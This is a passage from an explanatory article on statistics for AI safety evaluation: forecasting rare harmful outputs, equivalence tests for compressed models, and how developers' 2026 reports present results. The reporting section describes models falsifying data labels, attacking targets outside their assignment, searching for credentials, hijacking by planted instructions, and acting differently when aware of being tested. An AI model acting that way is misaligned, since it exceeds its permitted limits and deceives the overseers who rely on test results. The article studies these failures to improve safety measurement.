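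One study forecast how likely models were to produce harmful outputs when asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When it used 900 requests to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the average request. However, most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model's logits. The forecasts also assume that later requests resemble the tested ones, but attackers can change their approach.

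Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability that a reply is harmful. They alter the model's internal state to make harmful replies more common, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one, so a reply that is 100 times as likely in the altered model counts as one hundredth of a reply. 500 samples are then enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and devote more of the sampling to partial replies that seem likely to end in a failure.

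An accurate estimate of the probability of harm for one wording of a request may not apply to another. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests, and the estimated probability often shifted by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimate rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most harmful paraphrase. The highest of 25 estimates exaggerates the typical shift, but a user may type any of those wordings, including the most harmful one.

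Forecasts from small samples can also be badly wrong. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied the tail index of toxicity scores for models' replies. This index measures how slowly extreme values become rarer. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to the input of Qwen2.5-3B appeared to raise the index by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. The pilot had only 100 replies in the tail, while a reliable test for a difference of 0.1 needs at least 1,570. The pilot had nevertheless passed a standard check of how well the fitted curve matched the data.

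The scale of the scores caused another error. Toxicity scores cannot exceed 1, and on that scale the score distributions of four models appeared to have heavy tails, with an index of 0.9 to 1.2. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds and looked further into the tail, the index was between −0.18 and 0, which indicates a light tail.

Zhou's results do not refute the forecasts by Jones and colleagues, who assume a light tail on a transformed scale instead of estimating the index. The log-odds results are close to that assumption, although they concern a different behaviour. But chance can affect a trend fitted to ten points at least as much as an index fitted to 100, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to the test set used. A developer can check this sensitivity by repeating the forecast on different subsets of the requests, and should expect the forecast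 to give the right order of magnitude at best.

### Testing for equivalence

A developer who wants to replace a model with a compressed copy needs evidence that nothing important has changed. An equivalence test, such as Rane's test of excess flips, can provide that evidence, but a non-significant difference cannot. The test uses a margin fixed in advance, which is the largest acceptable difference. The copy passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside that margin.

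Suppose the margin is ±1 percentage point, the copy refuses 0.3 points fewer harmful requests than the original, and 4% of the labels change:

| Requests | 95% interval for the difference | Significant? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.5 to +0.9 points | No | Not shown |
| 10,000 | −0.7 to +0.1 points | No | Yes |
| 100,000 | −0.4 to −0.2 points | Yes | Yes |

The smallest test finds no significant difference but cannot rule out a drop of 1.5 points. The largest test detects a drop but also shows that it is small enough to accept.

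The test needs more requests when more labels change. In Kaya's comparison of 8-bit copies with their originals, about 10% of labels changed in two of the three models. At that rate, the test would need about 10,500 requests to give a copy with the same true refusal rate as its original an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 1 percentage point.

The margin should depend on how much harm a change would cause. If a service receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, a drop of 1 percentage point in its refusal rate means ten more harmful replies a day, which may be acceptable for mild insults but not for help with weapons. If only a drop matters, the tester can check just that side of the interval. Refusals of harmless requests need a separate margin.

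Zhou used equivalence tests to select pairs of models with practically the same average toxicity, both across all replies and in the worst tenth. Halving or doubling the margins did not change the study's conclusion, which is a useful check when a margin is partly arbitrary. Shi and colleagues set a margin of 1 point for utility loss. Without the impossible outcomes, the estimated loss was 0.60 points, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.86, so it was detectable but smaller than the margin. An interval that allowed for differences between training runs included zero.

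### How developers and testers report results

Developers' reports in 2026 mainly give event rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares most of its rates with those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gives 95% intervals for some. In one test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and a monitor graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at severity 3 or higher and Sol 73 times. Even if no task led to a flag for both models, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 for this difference.

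The size of the improvement depends on the severity cut-off. Astra had 53% fewer flags than Sol at severity 3 or higher, but only 30% fewer at severities 1 and 2. OpenAI also reports that Astra received more flags for searching for credentials, an increase that does not show in the totals.

In a test with very hard hacking tasks, Sol mounted a substantial attack on a decoy outside the assigned target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI says this does not establish that Astra would respect every limit in real use. The UK's AI Security Institute found violations when it simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 95% interval for the lower rate is 0.05%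 to 1.4%.

Apollo Research, an independent testing organisation, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. With only 100 runs of Astra, Apollo would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification. Apollo did not regard Astra's low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence about its alignment, partly because Astra's reasoning often mentioned that it was being tested. More runs make the estimated rate more precise, but they cannot correct for a model behaving differently in tests.

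Some rates already take the intended use into account. The testing company Gray Swan estimated how often at least one of 15 attempts to hijack a model through planted instructions would succeed, at 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. This rate is more relevant than the success rate of a single attempt for an operator whose attackers can keep trying.

Researchers usually convert graded scores to rates before publishing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a judge that scored Claude Mythos 5.2's test transcripts from 1 to 10 for signs that the model's awareness of being tested had shaped its choices. Anthropic reported the share that scored 6 or higher, which was 43%, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The cut-off has a clear meaning, because a 6 requires evidence linking the awareness to a specific choice, but the share does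 not show whether the other transcripts scored 1 or 5. cheema's main objection is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on the model's behaviour.

Developers base release decisions on more than a single rate. OpenAI released Astra despite the failures above, citing its improvement over Sol, and added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists evaluations, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and incident investigations as sources for risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment on eight claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Such arguments can combine evidence that has no common scale, but outsiders may find it hard to tell which test result would have changed the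 decision.

Incidents after deployment can also improve the tests. In July 2026, OpenAI described pausing internal use of a new model after several incidents and turning the observed failures into evaluations. Improvements on these evaluations then led to safer behaviour in real use. This supports the view that safety decisions should be based on incidents, at least where the harm from the first few is tolerable.

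### Measures for four decisions

The decision to release a model depends mainly on how often severe failures will occur in real use, so an event rate should come first, with estimated probabilities for failures too rare to count. Replacing a model with a compressed copy requires an equivalence test of the rates that matter. Flips and total variation show how much individual answers changed, even if the rates did not. Total variation is easier to compare between reports than KL.

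The case for prioritizing a continuous measure is strongest in monitoring, which is meant to warn before failures occur. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among incoming requests. Repeating a fixed set of borderline requests makes it easier to separate changes in the model from changes in what users ask. Neither method shows that anyone has been harmed, so the operator still needs to count failures in real traffic.

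| Decision | Primary measure | Supporting measure | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model | Rate of severe failures under realistic conditions, with an upper confidence limit | Estimated probability of harm for each request, and refusals of harmless requests | Treating zero observed failures as zero risk |
| Swapping in a compressed copy | Equivalence test of refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests | Flips beyond those in a null comparison, and total variation | Treating stable accuracy or a non-significant difference as proof that nothing changed |
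| Comparing models | Both kinds of error on the same requests, weighted by their costs | Sensitivity (d′), and results across a range of cut-offs | Ranking models by refusal rate alone, or comparing raw margins between models |
| Monitoring for drift | Change in the probability of harm on a fixed set of borderline requests, against a null comparison | Failure rate in real traffic | Keeping an old cut-off after an update, or mistaking noise from the serving system for drift |
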